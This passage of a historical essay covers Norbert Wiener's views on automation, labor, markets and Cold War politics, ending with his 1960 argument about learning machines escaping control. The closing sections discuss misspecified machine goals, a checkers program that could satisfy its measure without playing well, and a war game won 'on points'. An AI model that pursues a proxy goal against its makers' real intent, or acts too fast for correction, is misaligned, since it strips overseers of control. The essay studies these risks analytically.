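Wiener told Reuther that he did not want to help in "selling labor down the river". He argued that any labor competing with slave labor, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical", had to accept the slaves' conditions of work. In *Cybernetics* he had written that "the key word of this statement is *competition*". Machines do unpleasant work without suffering, which might be good for humanity, but harm comes when employers compare them with people purely by cost.

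For example, suppose a machine costs $40,000 over five years, including power and repairs, and does the work of four people. The most that an employer would then pay each of them is:

cost of the machine ÷ (years of use × workers replaced) = $40,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = $2,000 a year

If the four workers earn $3,000 each, the employer pays $12,000 a year for work that the machine does for $8,000. The workers can keep their jobs only by accepting a pay cut of a third. If the machine's cost falls by half, they can earn no more than $1,000 each, however hard or well they work. Wiener's own example was the laborer with a pick and shovel, who cannot live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The comparison with slavery fails here, because a slave's owner has to feed him, while the owner of a steam shovel owes nothing to the men it has replaced.

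The calculation assumes that the machine does the same work equally well, that the employer may dismiss people freely, that the amount of work stays the same, and that the workers have nowhere better to go. If another employer will pay them $3,000, the machine takes their jobs without lowering their wages. If the machine needs one of the four workers to run it, it replaces only three, and the limit rises to about $2,670. That operator may earn more than before because his work now produces more. Cheaper goods can also sell in larger quantities, so the factory may need more people for the tasks the machine cannot do. Wiener's claim is therefore strongest for people whose whole job a machine can do and who have no other skill to sell.

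His plan for union-made machines is weak on the same figures. If the union earned $10,000 on each machine, that would come to $2,000 a year against $12,000 in lost wages. The employer would save another $4,000 a year. Even if the union won all of that in bargaining, the displaced workers would recover only half their pay.

### Reuther's reply and the council that never met

Reuther answered Wiener's letter by telegram on August 17, saying that he was "deeply interested" and would like to meet as soon as the union had finished its talks with the Ford Motor Company. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation*, which wants unions to spend their reserves on technology, mistakenly assumes that he "most likely" ignored the letter. In September, the front page of United Automobile Worker (1949), the union's newspaper, reported that Ford had been told to negotiate or face notice of the contract's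 end. It also showed Reuther at a pension rally with Ford employees, some of whom had worked there for more than forty years. Wiener thought this kind of pressing business kept union leaders from looking further ahead.

Wiener and Reuther kept writing to each other and planned a council of scientists and union leaders, but they never set it up. Their correspondence from 1949 to 1952 fills one folder at Wayne State University in Detroit, according to SNAC's catalogue entry *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952*. The Korean War probably did much to end the plan. Early in the war, Wiener wrote to Reuther that a certain type of businessman and a certain type of military man saw it as a chance to get rid of the unions "once and for all", and that this trend could easily turn into fascism. Wiener also had no organization behind him, and Reuther, who had contracts to negotiate, had little time to create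 one. Reuther does not seem to have rejected the idea. In a speech after the CIO merged with its rival, the American Federation of Labor (AFL), in 1955, he still hoped to create "some formal mechanism" for closer relations with scientists and educators.

A few years after Wiener coined "cybernetics", Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that he was guest of honor at a dinner meeting of the Society for the Advancement of Management in Manhattan. He gave the managers his usual warning that automatic factories might come too quickly. Many businessmen agreed that the revolution had begun, but that did not commit them to slowing it down.

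The UAW developed its own policy without Wiener. The trade magazine Computers and Automation (1955) reprinted a report by the union's committee on automation. Reuther wanted to share the gains and protect incomes while the factories changed. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in *Dissent*, quotes him as wanting a "stabilized reservoir of purchasing power during the transition years". The union accepted the machines and bargained over the consequences, so its policy was closer to Wiener's idea of sharing the profits than to suppressing them. But it left ownership and design to the companies.

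Some workers thought Reuther accepted too much. Critics on the left said he refused to support Ford workers who resisted automation in 1954 and told them not to fight progress. They also accused John L. Lewis of the mineworkers of welcoming an automatic coal-cutting machine during the strike of 1949–50, when miners defied his order and refused to return to work until they had won changes in their working conditions. These are hostile accounts, and Reuther could have replied that a strike against machines at Ford would have helped General Motors. But the miners' strike shows that workers could object to how a machine changed their work without wanting to abolish it.

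Shorter hours were another possible answer to automation. According to the socialist magazine ISR, a local electrical workers' union struck for a 25-hour week at about the same pay during Kennedy's presidency and won easily, to the "consternation" of Reuther and AFL-CIO president George Meany. The members had little to fear from automation itself, since their work had changed through better tools, such as a machine for pulling heavy cable. They were also among the best-placed workers in the country, with jobs that passed from father to son. Their success shows that a strong union could turn higher productivity into free time, but most workers lacked that bargaining power.

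### How the forecast turned out

In 1950 Wiener made his prediction more dramatic, claiming that automation would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" (quoted by the Marxist writer Paul Mattick, 1962). That August, with the Korean War under way, he told the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* that Moscow and the new mechanical brains might together bring the United States a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (reprinted on the website Afflictor).

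The mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not arrive on his timetable. The official American unemployment rate was about 5 percent in 1950 and about 3 percent in 1952, when the two years he had allowed for a wartime crisis ended. The condition for that forecast was arguably not met, because Korea was a limited war and the government never had to replace mobilized workers with machines. His longer period of ten to twenty years ended in 1969, when unemployment was about 3.5 percent. In 2025 it was between 4 and 5 percent.

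*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a LessWrong post written as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, blamed Wiener's error on his relying on one argument that seemed strong and ignoring conventional economics. It borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. In the example, a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten of each. If automation halves the labor in a hot dog, ten hot dogs and ten buns need only twenty units. Wiener would expect the other ten units to go idle, while the economist expects them to move to other work until the same thirty units make fifteen hot dogs and fifteen buns.

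The example depends on people wanting the extra food and on workers being able to change jobs. Commenters on the post also objected that someone who loses a union factory job and finds one at Wal-Mart is still employed but poorer. One pointed out that the share of American men in the labor force had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent. The post's author replied that more men were now studying, that many lived long past retirement, and that women's participation had risen by about 25 percentage points. These reasons explain much of the fall, but they don't show how much of it came from machines.

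Wiener's predictions were much more accurate for particular industries. Beginning in the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 UAW members, according to a paper that the post quotes. The typographers' trade disappeared, as he had warned. In the 1950s Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, called the fear of automation "just plain silly", as Time's *Automation* reported. He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had grown by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950 despite dial telephones. By 1995 Noble was listing telephone operators, along with printers and bank tellers, among the people whose jobs had gone. Meany called automation "a curse to our society" at an AFL-CIO convention, and Time's *Smash the Machines* treated this as strange when 70 million Americans had jobs. Both could be right,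 since total employment can be high even when workers in particular trades have lost their jobs.

Noble thought that even overall unemployment figures supported the pessimists. Canadian unemployment averaged 2.7 percent in the 1940s, 5.1 percent in the 1960s and 9.3 percent in the 1980s, and reached about 11 percent in the early 1990s. He concluded that information technology was making unemployment permanent. But the rate later fell well below 11 percent while computers spread much further, so his figures do not show that computers were the main cause.

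Wiener's defenders can also say that his forecast has not had a fair test. He wrote that the average person would have nothing to sell once the second industrial revolution was "accomplished", meaning once machines had devalued the brain as the first revolution had devalued the arm. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that machines had so far mostly replaced human limbs. That argument defends Wiener's general claim, but not the date he gave Reuther.

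The question has come up again now that AI systems do clerical and other mental work. Keumars Afifi-Sabet writes in TechRadar, in *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener*, that automation has not meaningfully raised unemployment but that AI has affected the number of entry-level jobs. Young people who cannot get those jobs may find other work, and total employment would then hardly change.

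## Markets, communism and power in The Human Use of Human Beings

Wiener expected automation to hurt workers because employers would buy machines in a market that put no value on the people the machines replaced. He had already attacked the theory behind such markets in the last chapter of *Cybernetics* (1948). The theory holds that when each trader buys as low and sells as high as he can, prices settle down and everyone benefits. Wiener called this kind of self-regulation homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature steady. He thought the evidence, "such as it is", went against "this simple-minded theory".

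"The market is a game", Wiener wrote, comparing it to Monopoly. He therefore thought game theory applied to it. The theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944, assumes that every player follows the cleverest possible policy. Wiener argued that when many such players compete, they form coalitions and then betray them, so the game never settles.

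For example, suppose three traders can share $300, and any two of them can decide the split. If A and B take $150 each, C can offer B $200 and keep $100. A can then win C over by offering $150, and so on. A split will last only if no two traders could do better by themselves, which means that each pair must already hold at least $300:

a + b ≥ 300, b + c ≥ 300, a + c ≥ 300

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 900, so the three traders would need $450 between them. There is only $300, so any split gives at least one of them a reason to break it.

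Some markets do settle. Suppose a man has a horse he doesn't need, and one buyer would pay up to $100 for it and another up to $80. If the first buyer gets it at any price from $80 to $100, no two of the three can make a deal that leaves both better off. So Wiener could not prove, just by calling markets games, that they never settle. Unstable coalitions may even help customers, since companies that agree to keep prices high are often tempted to undercut one another. The Vienna economists Hanappi and Hanappi-Egger (2001) consider Wiener's chapter still relevant, but think fifty years of later work on equilibrium and games modifies it. The history of booms and depressions gave Wiener better support for his claim.

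Wiener did not believe that real players were all clever, either. In a passage Adamson quotes, he wrote that the right mixture of "religion, pornography, and pseudo-science" would sell an illustrated newspaper, and that a mixture of "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" would get a young scientist to work on the atomic bomb. The advertiser, the party manager and the weapons recruiter all look for words that will produce the behavior they want, true or not.

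Wiener wanted "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He thought this would take a good deal of planning and struggle, "on the plane of ideas" if things went well, "and otherwise—who knows?" Adamson compares this to Malcolm X's "by any means necessary". The comparison is a stretch, because Wiener hoped the struggle would be over ideas and only wondered what would happen if it wasn't.

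Wiener also had reasons to doubt that anyone could plan such a society scientifically. He ended the same chapter of *Cybernetics* with a warning about the social sciences. People who investigate the stock market are likely to upset it, he wrote, and social statistics cover periods too short to support precise conclusions. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener (1964) gave the example of steel production figures, which change their meaning whenever an invention changes how steel is made or a new material competes with it. A planning ministry would have the same trouble with such figures as a business economist.

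### The book and its two editions

*The Human Use of Human Beings* starts from the physical principle that a closed system tends toward disorder, which physicists measure as entropy. Living things and societies stay ordered for a time by taking in information about their surroundings and acting on it. To last, a society therefore needs feedback from the people who carry out its orders. Wiener also thought that fixed, obedient roles wasted most of what a person could do, though they might suit ants, whose bodies leave little room for learning.

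In the first edition (1950), as Heims recounts, Wiener criticized organizations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". He called the book a protest against "this inhuman use of human beings". In the 1954 preface, he instead presented it as an account of how Willard Gibbs's statistical physics had changed science and people's attitude to life.

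The endings differ even more. In 1950 Wiener wrote that the Catholic Church and the Communist Party were crushing freedom of opinion between them, and that the United States was developing a rigidity of its own. He thought that military men and "great merchant princes" had studied Russian propaganda and liked it, and that the FBI, as a political censor, had become a counterpart to the GPU, the Soviet secret police. He saw loyalty oaths for teachers and congressional committee hearings as a new inquisition, whose organizers had adopted Communist methods but believed in nothing except hatred of Communism. He respected Communism for its loyalties and its insistence on "the dignity and the rights of the worker", and condemned mainly its ruthless techniques.

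Most of this is missing from the 1954 edition. Heims thinks the political atmosphere explains the change. That year the government held hearings and labeled J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, a security risk. Heims suggests that a publisher would have wanted a safer book, while Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and several other projects. This is only a guess, and Wiener must have agreed to the changes. He also kept some dangerous passages, including a comparison of Senator Joseph McCarthy with Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police, and a statement that it was becoming "more and more perilous" for an American to question market values.

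Wiener also kept his account of how industrialists treat a new invention. He wrote that they insist that the government leave it to private investors, take out all the profit there is, and let the public "pick up the pieces", as they had in lumber and mining. A factory owner could make quick money from automatic machines and leave before the crash reached him.

But in the revised edition Wiener added that two large meetings with business managers had "delighted" him. Many of those present recognized the social dangers of the new technology and their own obligations, and he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950. This fits his letter to Reuther, in which he said he would look for an industrial group with an honest labor policy if the union was not interested. Unlike many anti-corporate writers, Wiener could imagine a decent corporation. It is hard to see how one would survive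 in the market he had described in *Cybernetics*, where the greatest rewards go to players who break their agreements.

### Information, patents and secrecy

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of the 1954 edition, Wiener considered whether information could be property. He wrote that Americans valued a thing by "what it will bring in the open market", while the Church and Marxism did not. He declined to discuss whether this attitude was moral, but complained that it led people to misunderstand information.

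A good commodity keeps its value as it passes from hand to hand, and quantities of it add up. Gold does both, and so, apart from small losses, does electrical energy. Information does neither. Its amount is related to entropy with the sign reversed, so it tends to decrease as entropy tends to increase. Two pieces of information add up only when they are independent. Suppose that eight horses are equally likely to win a race. The information in a message, measured in bits, is:

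log₂ (possibilities before the message ÷ possibilities after it)

In a race where eight horses are equally likely to win, a tip that the winner is among the first four carries log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. A message that names the winner carries log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. A bettor who receives both has only 3 bits, because the first adds nothing to the second, whereas one ounce of gold added to three ounces always makes four.

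Wiener's example was a piece of gold jewelry. A pawnbroker will pay for the gold, but what he adds for the workmanship depends on fashion and on how many collectors are competing for such pieces. Art raises the same difficulty. A person can own a painting without appreciating it, or learn to appreciate it from reproductions. Copyright protects the exact words of a story, but studios can follow a successful film with a stream of inferior imitations.

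He thought patent law was out of date for a related reason. It was modeled on the craftsman, like Daniel Doyce in Dickens's *Little Dorrit*, who improved a device by trial and error in his shop. It gave him a temporary monopoly but gave nothing to the scientist who discovered a law of nature. Edison blurred this distinction by inventing the industrial research laboratory, which General Electric and the Bell Telephone company then copied on a much larger scale. Inventions now came from teams of scientists and depended so much on one another that it was hard to treat any one invention as separate property.

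This argument is weak in its use of the word "information". Wiener's measure records how much a message narrows down the possibilities, which has little to do with how useful the message is. A long list of random numbers scores very high but may be worthless. Many economists also start from Wiener's facts and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because ideas are so easy to copy, few people would pay to develop them without a temporary monopoly. Wiener's history of the laboratories is a stronger argument against patents because it shows that a law modeled on the lone craftsman had come to apply mostly to the work of large companies.

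He applied the same reasoning to military secrets. He argued that information was "more a matter of process than of storage", and that a country that locked up its research would soon be guarding outdated results. In his example from the war, three separate military projects ran into a type of integral equation that he had helped to solve. Secrecy rules kept the groups from sharing the solution, so they had to solve it independently, which wasted at least six months. He thought an enemy would have had to make very good use of the solution to do as much harm. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain," he wrote, referring to the French border forts that the Germans bypassed in 1940. The same argument counts against his own refusal to share his missile paper, a refusal he had admitted could only be a protest.

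### People as parts of a machine

Wiener thought that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in its mechanism, not in music. He thought people like this would let a machine decide for them without asking what principles it worked on.

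He then extended the warning to organizations. When an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". His examples of such machines were "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations". A corporation could be as dangerous as the djinnee in the bottle, because like a machine it would pursue whatever goal people had set for it. The passage is certainly anti-corporate, but corporations are only one of his four examples. Wiener had done weapons research for the government during the war and taught at a university with vast laboratories, and a Soviet ministry would have fitted his description just as well.

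### Dubarle's governing machine

The question of who gives a machine its purposes also came up in Wiener's answer to Dubarle, the friar who had imagined a governing machine in his review of *Cybernetics*. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the review appeared barely two months after the book, partly because the Paris publisher Hermann had asked Wiener for the book and issued it jointly with MIT. Dubarle grouped the new calculators with machines that read to the blind, sort records, run postal-check accounts, predict the paths of aircraft and play chess. He thought the data a governing machine collected would make the state the best-informed player in every "game" its citizens play, including business and politics. The state could then offer any other player a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". It would need no violence, because it could foresee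 and defeat any independent move.

Dubarle doubted that this would be possible soon. People react to what happens to them, so the rules of the game change while the state is playing. If a government raises a tax because it predicts few protests, people who learn that it was counting on their silence may protest for that reason. The Gallup Poll had just failed to predict the American election of 1948. Dubarle thought such predictions could be stable only if most people were so ignorant that a skilled player could exploit them, or had enough good will to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared the result would be a world state "worse than hell for every clear mind".

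Wiener agreed about the danger and thought it came from the people who would own the machine. By itself the machine was "helpless", without "a one-thousandth part" of a human being's independent purpose. It could dominate only a society where the differences between individuals had disappeared. The machine works with averages, so if people react in very different ways, its predictions are poor and the state using it will often lose. Rulers who use propaganda and censorship to make people alike improve its predictions without improving the machine.

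Wiener thought something like this was already happening. American agencies were applying game theory to military problems, and he suspected the Russians had refined it by taking the opponent's fatigue into account. In that sense, "a sort of *machine à gouverner*" was operating on both sides of the Cold War. It was a "machine-like group of men" who made policy by mechanical rules.

This passage is the best evidence that in 1954 Wiener feared misuse by the powerful more than loss of control, but Adamson overstates what it shows. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel had credited Wiener with the theory that machines would eventually make decisions "independently of any judgment by men". Adamson says that Mandel was wrong and quotes the answer to Dubarle as proof. But he replaces its opening words, which name Dubarle's machine, with "threat of automatic machinery" in square brackets, so that a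 judgment about one crude device reads as a judgment about machines in general. A few pages later Wiener wrote that a machine able to learn "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions people would have made or would accept. Mandel was closer to the text than Adamson allows, and after 1959 Wiener said much more about the danger of machines making decisions independently of people.

Dubarle himself soon lost interest in the governing machine. In September 1950 he wrote in the magazine *Esprit* that the means for such a government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it. The editor, Albert Béguin, kept attacking technocrats who recognized no law except measurable efficiency. Triclot notes that Dubarle had missed the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any program. He drew his picture from French plans for computers organized like an office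 full of clerks. The main project of that kind was abandoned in 1952.

### The Soviet attack on cybernetics

Communists did not at first recognize Wiener as an ally. *Russian Scandals* (Gerovitch, 2001) records that cybernetics got a reputation in the Soviet Union as a "modish pseudo-science". The Communist press in France treated it as an American fraud. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks, one of them in a 1951 collection titled *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism*. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, he called cybernetics "utterly hostile to the people and to science". As support he cited Wiener's remark that computers were bound to devalue the human brain, which Wiener had meant as a warning on the workers' behalf.

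Soviet engineers needed cybernetic ideas despite the government's hostility to Western science. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* describes how the government ordered scientists both to "criticize and destroy" Western science and to "overtake and surpass" it. Some builders of the first Soviet computer denounced Wiener's cybernetics in print while praising their own work, which used cybernetic ideas.

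Stalin died in 1953, and in November 1954 the philosopher Ernst Kolman defended cybernetics before a shocked audience at the Academy of Social Sciences in Moscow, according to *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*. Under Khrushchev the field became a movement to reform Soviet science. When Wiener visited Moscow in 1960, admirers crowded in to interview him. By the early 1960s the official phrase was "science in the service of communism", Gerovitch writes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), but by the end of the decade the movement had become a shallow fashion. Wiener's politics had changed little in these years, so the Soviet verdicts on him are poor evidence of his politics.

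### The dispute over a label

Wiener tested the new tolerance himself in 1961, when the Moscow journal *Voprosy Filosofii* printed an article of his. He argued that science helps to keep a society in balance, but that each generation has to reassess how. He also protested against rigidity in the social use of science, "both in Russia and elsewhere". The journal printed a considerably longer article beside his, listing his errors from a strictly Marxist point of view. Wiener thought the reaction at home would have been almost as strong if he had published there first.

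In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener argued that neither Marxism nor a fixed idea of free enterprise could keep society in balance. Marx had written in the middle of the first industrial revolution and Adam Smith even earlier, while the world was now well into the second. "The thesis which I wish to maintain is neither pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity," he wrote. He also attacked "gadget worshipers", people who prefer machines to human subordinates because machines never talk back. He knew them best from his own world of the profit motive, but thought they also existed under communism. He called using automation for personal profit or nuclear war a sin, which he named simony after the medieval trade in church offices.

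Wiener's dislike of rigidity drew on religion, at least for its vocabulary. The Manichaeans, an ancient sect, believed in an evil power that fights against good, while Saint Augustine regarded evil as the absence of good. Wiener thought scientists had to be Augustinians, since nature is confusing but does not deliberately deceive them. He considered people who had sworn loyalty to a side unfit for the best scientific work because they learn to expect tricks everywhere, whether they followed Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, or Lenin. He thought Marx's own view had been Augustinian but communism in practice was Manichaean.

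Adamson nevertheless titles his essay *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*. He admits that Wiener avoided political labels, and makes his case from what Wiener said and did:

- Wiener refused to join in attacks on Communists, and threatened to resign from MIT if it dismissed a colleague for Communist affiliations.
- In 1956, at the height of the Cold War, he wrote that some of what Communists had stood for between the wars belonged to "the attitudes of every decent man".
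- He worked with Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis at the Indian Statistical Institute to help India develop modern industry.
- Marxist writers, including Mandel, cited him with approval.

Wiener's threat to resign over a colleague's job took courage, but a liberal who disliked communism could have made it too. Approval from Marxists doesn't make him a Marxist either, and that approval had limits, since Fenwick in *Labor Action* had called his refusal of military work utopian. The strongest evidence that he was a socialist is the sentence in *Cybernetics* about a society based on something other than buying and selling, but he never said who should own the factories. Adamson also calls him a dialectician and a materialist, whereas Heims places him closer to existentialism and points out that the struggle that mattered to him was against disorder, not between classes. "Left-leaning" describes him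 well, but "socialist" implies a program he didn't have, and "anti-corporate" leaves out that he distrusted armies and government departments just as much.

Wiener's advice on India shows how little he relied on doctrine. In 1956 he wrote that the automatic factory needs few people at the bottom but many highly trained engineers and a small group of skilled maintenance workers, and that India could supply both "within a matter of decades". Adamson sees this as opposition to an international order that left poor countries with old technology and inferior jobs. The advice was generous but odd coming from Wiener, because he had told American unions that automatic factories would put masses of people out of work, and India had far more unskilled workers to employ.

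Wiener's record on race was good for his time. He wrote in 1954 that the United States would fall short of its ideal of communication as long as white supremacy belonged to the creed of a large part of the country. He suspected that people outside Europe saw Hiroshima as proof that Americans would use the bomb differently against "Asiatics and blacks". Yet in *God & Golem, Inc.*, he mocked economists for dressing up vague ideas in calculus by comparing them to "primitive peoples" who adopt Western clothes and parliaments as if they were magic rites. He added that the economists showed scarcely more discernment than "some of the emerging African nations in the assertion of their rights". He wrote this in 1963, when many of those nations had been independent for three years or less. The joke works only if the reader already finds African claims to self-government slightly ridiculous.

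## Learning machines and loss of control, 1959–1964

In 1954 Wiener thought a machine for governing people would be too crude to escape their control. By 1959 IBM had a program that learned to play checkers better than the man who wrote it, and Wiener took this as a sign that control could fail. He said so in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on December 27, 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, published an adapted version on May 6, 1960, under the title "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

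### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote his checkers program in his spare time. The first version that could learn was ready in 1955, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. His paper on it appeared in July 1959, five months before Wiener's lecture. Samuel chose checkers because the rules are simple but the game is far too large to work out completely. He calculated that a computer considering three moves every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries to do so.

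So the program looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when captures were possible. It scored the positions it might reach and assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of the advantage in pieces and sixteen other features at a time, drawn from a list of thirty-eight.

Wiener described a machine that stops now and then to review its past games. Samuel's program learned after every move, by comparing an earlier score with a later and better-informed one:

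delta = score found by looking ahead from the present position − score given at the previous move

Suppose the program scores its position at 2. One move later it looks ahead and finds that the likely course of play leads to a position worth 6. Delta is 4, so the first score was too low. The features that counted in the program's favor probably deserved more weight, and those that counted against it less. If looking ahead gives −3 instead, delta is −5 and the correction goes the other way. The program kept a running record of how often the sign of each feature agreed with the sign of delta, and gave the largest weights to the features with the strongest record.

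Samuel also made the program play against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights during each game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to push its learning in a new direction. In the first test Alpha played very badly for seven games, but by the twenty-eighth its human opponents called it a better-than-average player. In a second test the program detected after 13 or 14 games that many of its features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting advantages as drawbacks.

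Samuel said his checkers program needed 8 or 10 hours to outplay him, and Wiener said 10 to 20. Samuel's skill at checkers matters more than this difference. Wiener admitted in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. The program therefore proved only that a machine can surpass its programmer at a task, but Wiener's argument required no more than that.

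Samuel did not let the program change the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, because this rule defined its task. If he had reversed the rule's sign, he wrote, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces. He added in a footnote that a program free to choose all its features might simply count the squares on the board. The learning method rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, and since the number of squares never changes, the scores would always agree but would have nothing to do with playing well. The fixed rule kept the program from meeting its measure of success perfectly without learning to play well.

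### The argument of 1960

Wiener disputed the common inference that a machine must always remain under its makers' control because nothing can come out of it that people have not put into it. Samuel had done most of the programming himself, but he could not foresee the program's moves or the weights it would arrive at. Wiener argued that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

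Wiener thought that people could perhaps understand any machine sooner or later, but that a fast machine might finish its task long before they did. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 132 feet before he touches the brake.

Learning made the problem worse. A tic-tac-toe player can consider every possible move, but chess, business and war have no such complete theory, so good players study how their actual opponents have behaved. In Wiener's example, Admiral Nelson could take bold risks because he knew from earlier battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. Against a perfect enemy, the same risks might have lost him his fleet. A learning machine also forms its policy from experience, so its designer no longer knows all the steps behind a decision or the purpose of a particular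 move.

Being able to stop the machine is not enough if its owners don't know that they should. Wiener compared such owners to patients with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they no longer get signals from their muscles and tendons about their body's position.

His everyday example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production. It may bankrupt him with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The size of the loss is:

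unsold bottles = (bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days before the owner stops the factory

Wiener gave no figures, but suppose that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000. After 180 days the owner has 4,000 × 180 = 720,000 unsold bottles. If he had counted his stock every week, he would have noticed the surplus when it was at most 28,000. Now suppose that new machinery makes 30,000 bottles a day while sales stay the same. The surplus grows by 24,000 a day and reaches 4,320,000 after 180 days, so tripling the output makes the surplus six times as large. If 100,000 unsold bottles are enough to ruin the owner, he has 25 days to react with the old machinery and about four with the new.

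A real owner would notice that his warehouse was full, so the example works only if he gets no reports. It also shows that the fault lies partly in the instruction, because he wanted profit but asked for production. A better instruction is hard to find, since a factory programmed to maximize sales might sell every bottle at a loss.

Wiener thought old stories about magic taught the same lesson, because magic in them carries out commands literally. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Wiener added that if the boy had had to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. He also expected trouble in the real world wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" worked together and one had only an incomplete idea of the other's purpose.

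In the article's best-known sentence, he therefore warned that if people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that it has the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Only people who give up the power to interrupt a machine need to get its purpose right the first time. Others can start with an imperfect purpose and correct it as they go along. Samuel could do this because a bad game of checkers did no harm and he could always restore an earlier version of the program.

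### The war game and the clever slave

Wiener used nuclear war as his example of a purpose that nobody could correct. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. The machines could not learn from real wars, because the experience would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons changed too quickly for old wars to be a guide. The programmers would have to train them on a war game, and somebody would have to define victory in it. A machine might then win "on points" while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including survival.

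For example, suppose a war game awards a point for each enemy city destroyed. An attack that destroys ten cities and loses nine scores 10, while keeping the peace scores 0, so the machine attacks. If the programmers subtract a point for each city their own side loses, the attack still scores 10 − 9 = 1, which is higher than peace. For peace to score higher, they have to count each lost city more than 10/9 times as heavily as each enemy city destroyed. They also have to include hunger, disease and fallout in the score, because any harm they leave out won't affect the machine's choice.

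Wiener had no evidence that anyone was building such a machine. In 1964 he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia, the United States or both were toying with the idea. His argument about the definition of victory does not depend on whether they were, and it also applies to generals who plan from war games without a computer.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He had earlier used slavery to explain why workers could not compete with machines, but now he focused on the master. An owner wants his slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient, and Wiener thought these wishes contradicted each other. He wrote that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master's actions. He thought that as machines became more capable, the "dominance of the machine" that Samuel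 Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

Wiener's comparison of the machine to a Greek slave is weaker than the rest of the article. The slave had interests of his own before he met his master, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. Samuel's program beat Samuel without disobeying him. But a master can also lose control of a perfectly loyal servant if he depends on advice he can't check. This possibility fits Wiener's earlier point that a fast machine's reasoning is hard to follow.

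At the end of the article, Wiener reversed the two speeds and treated the human being as the fast partner in the development of science. Science develops so slowly that fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of the process and can hardly judge whether his work will serve the ends he cares about. Wiener concluded that people had no right to assume that using new powers faster was better.

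### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on September 16, 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine had no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, produced only what people had put into it. Its apparent intentions were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion and people were as mechanical as machines.

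Samuel's insistence that a machine only follows instructions is a good answer to the idea that machines will rebel, and Wiener had invited it by writing about slaves who dominate their masters. But it does not answer Wiener's main argument, and it supports his comparison of machines to genies, which do exactly what people ask. The owner of the bottle factory is in trouble because the factory has no will of its own and keeps carrying out his order.

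Samuel concedes still more with his phrase about subsidiary intentions, because a programmer may specify the rules for deriving them without knowing what they will be. In Samuel's first test, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at some point, and he had not chosen the order. A poor intermediate aim loses a game when the program plays checkers, but it could start a war if the program controlled weapons.

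Wiener would also not have worried much about having to choose between magic and a mechanical human will. He could have accepted something close to the second, because cybernetics had always described people and machines with one theory and he had defined purpose by what an observer sees.

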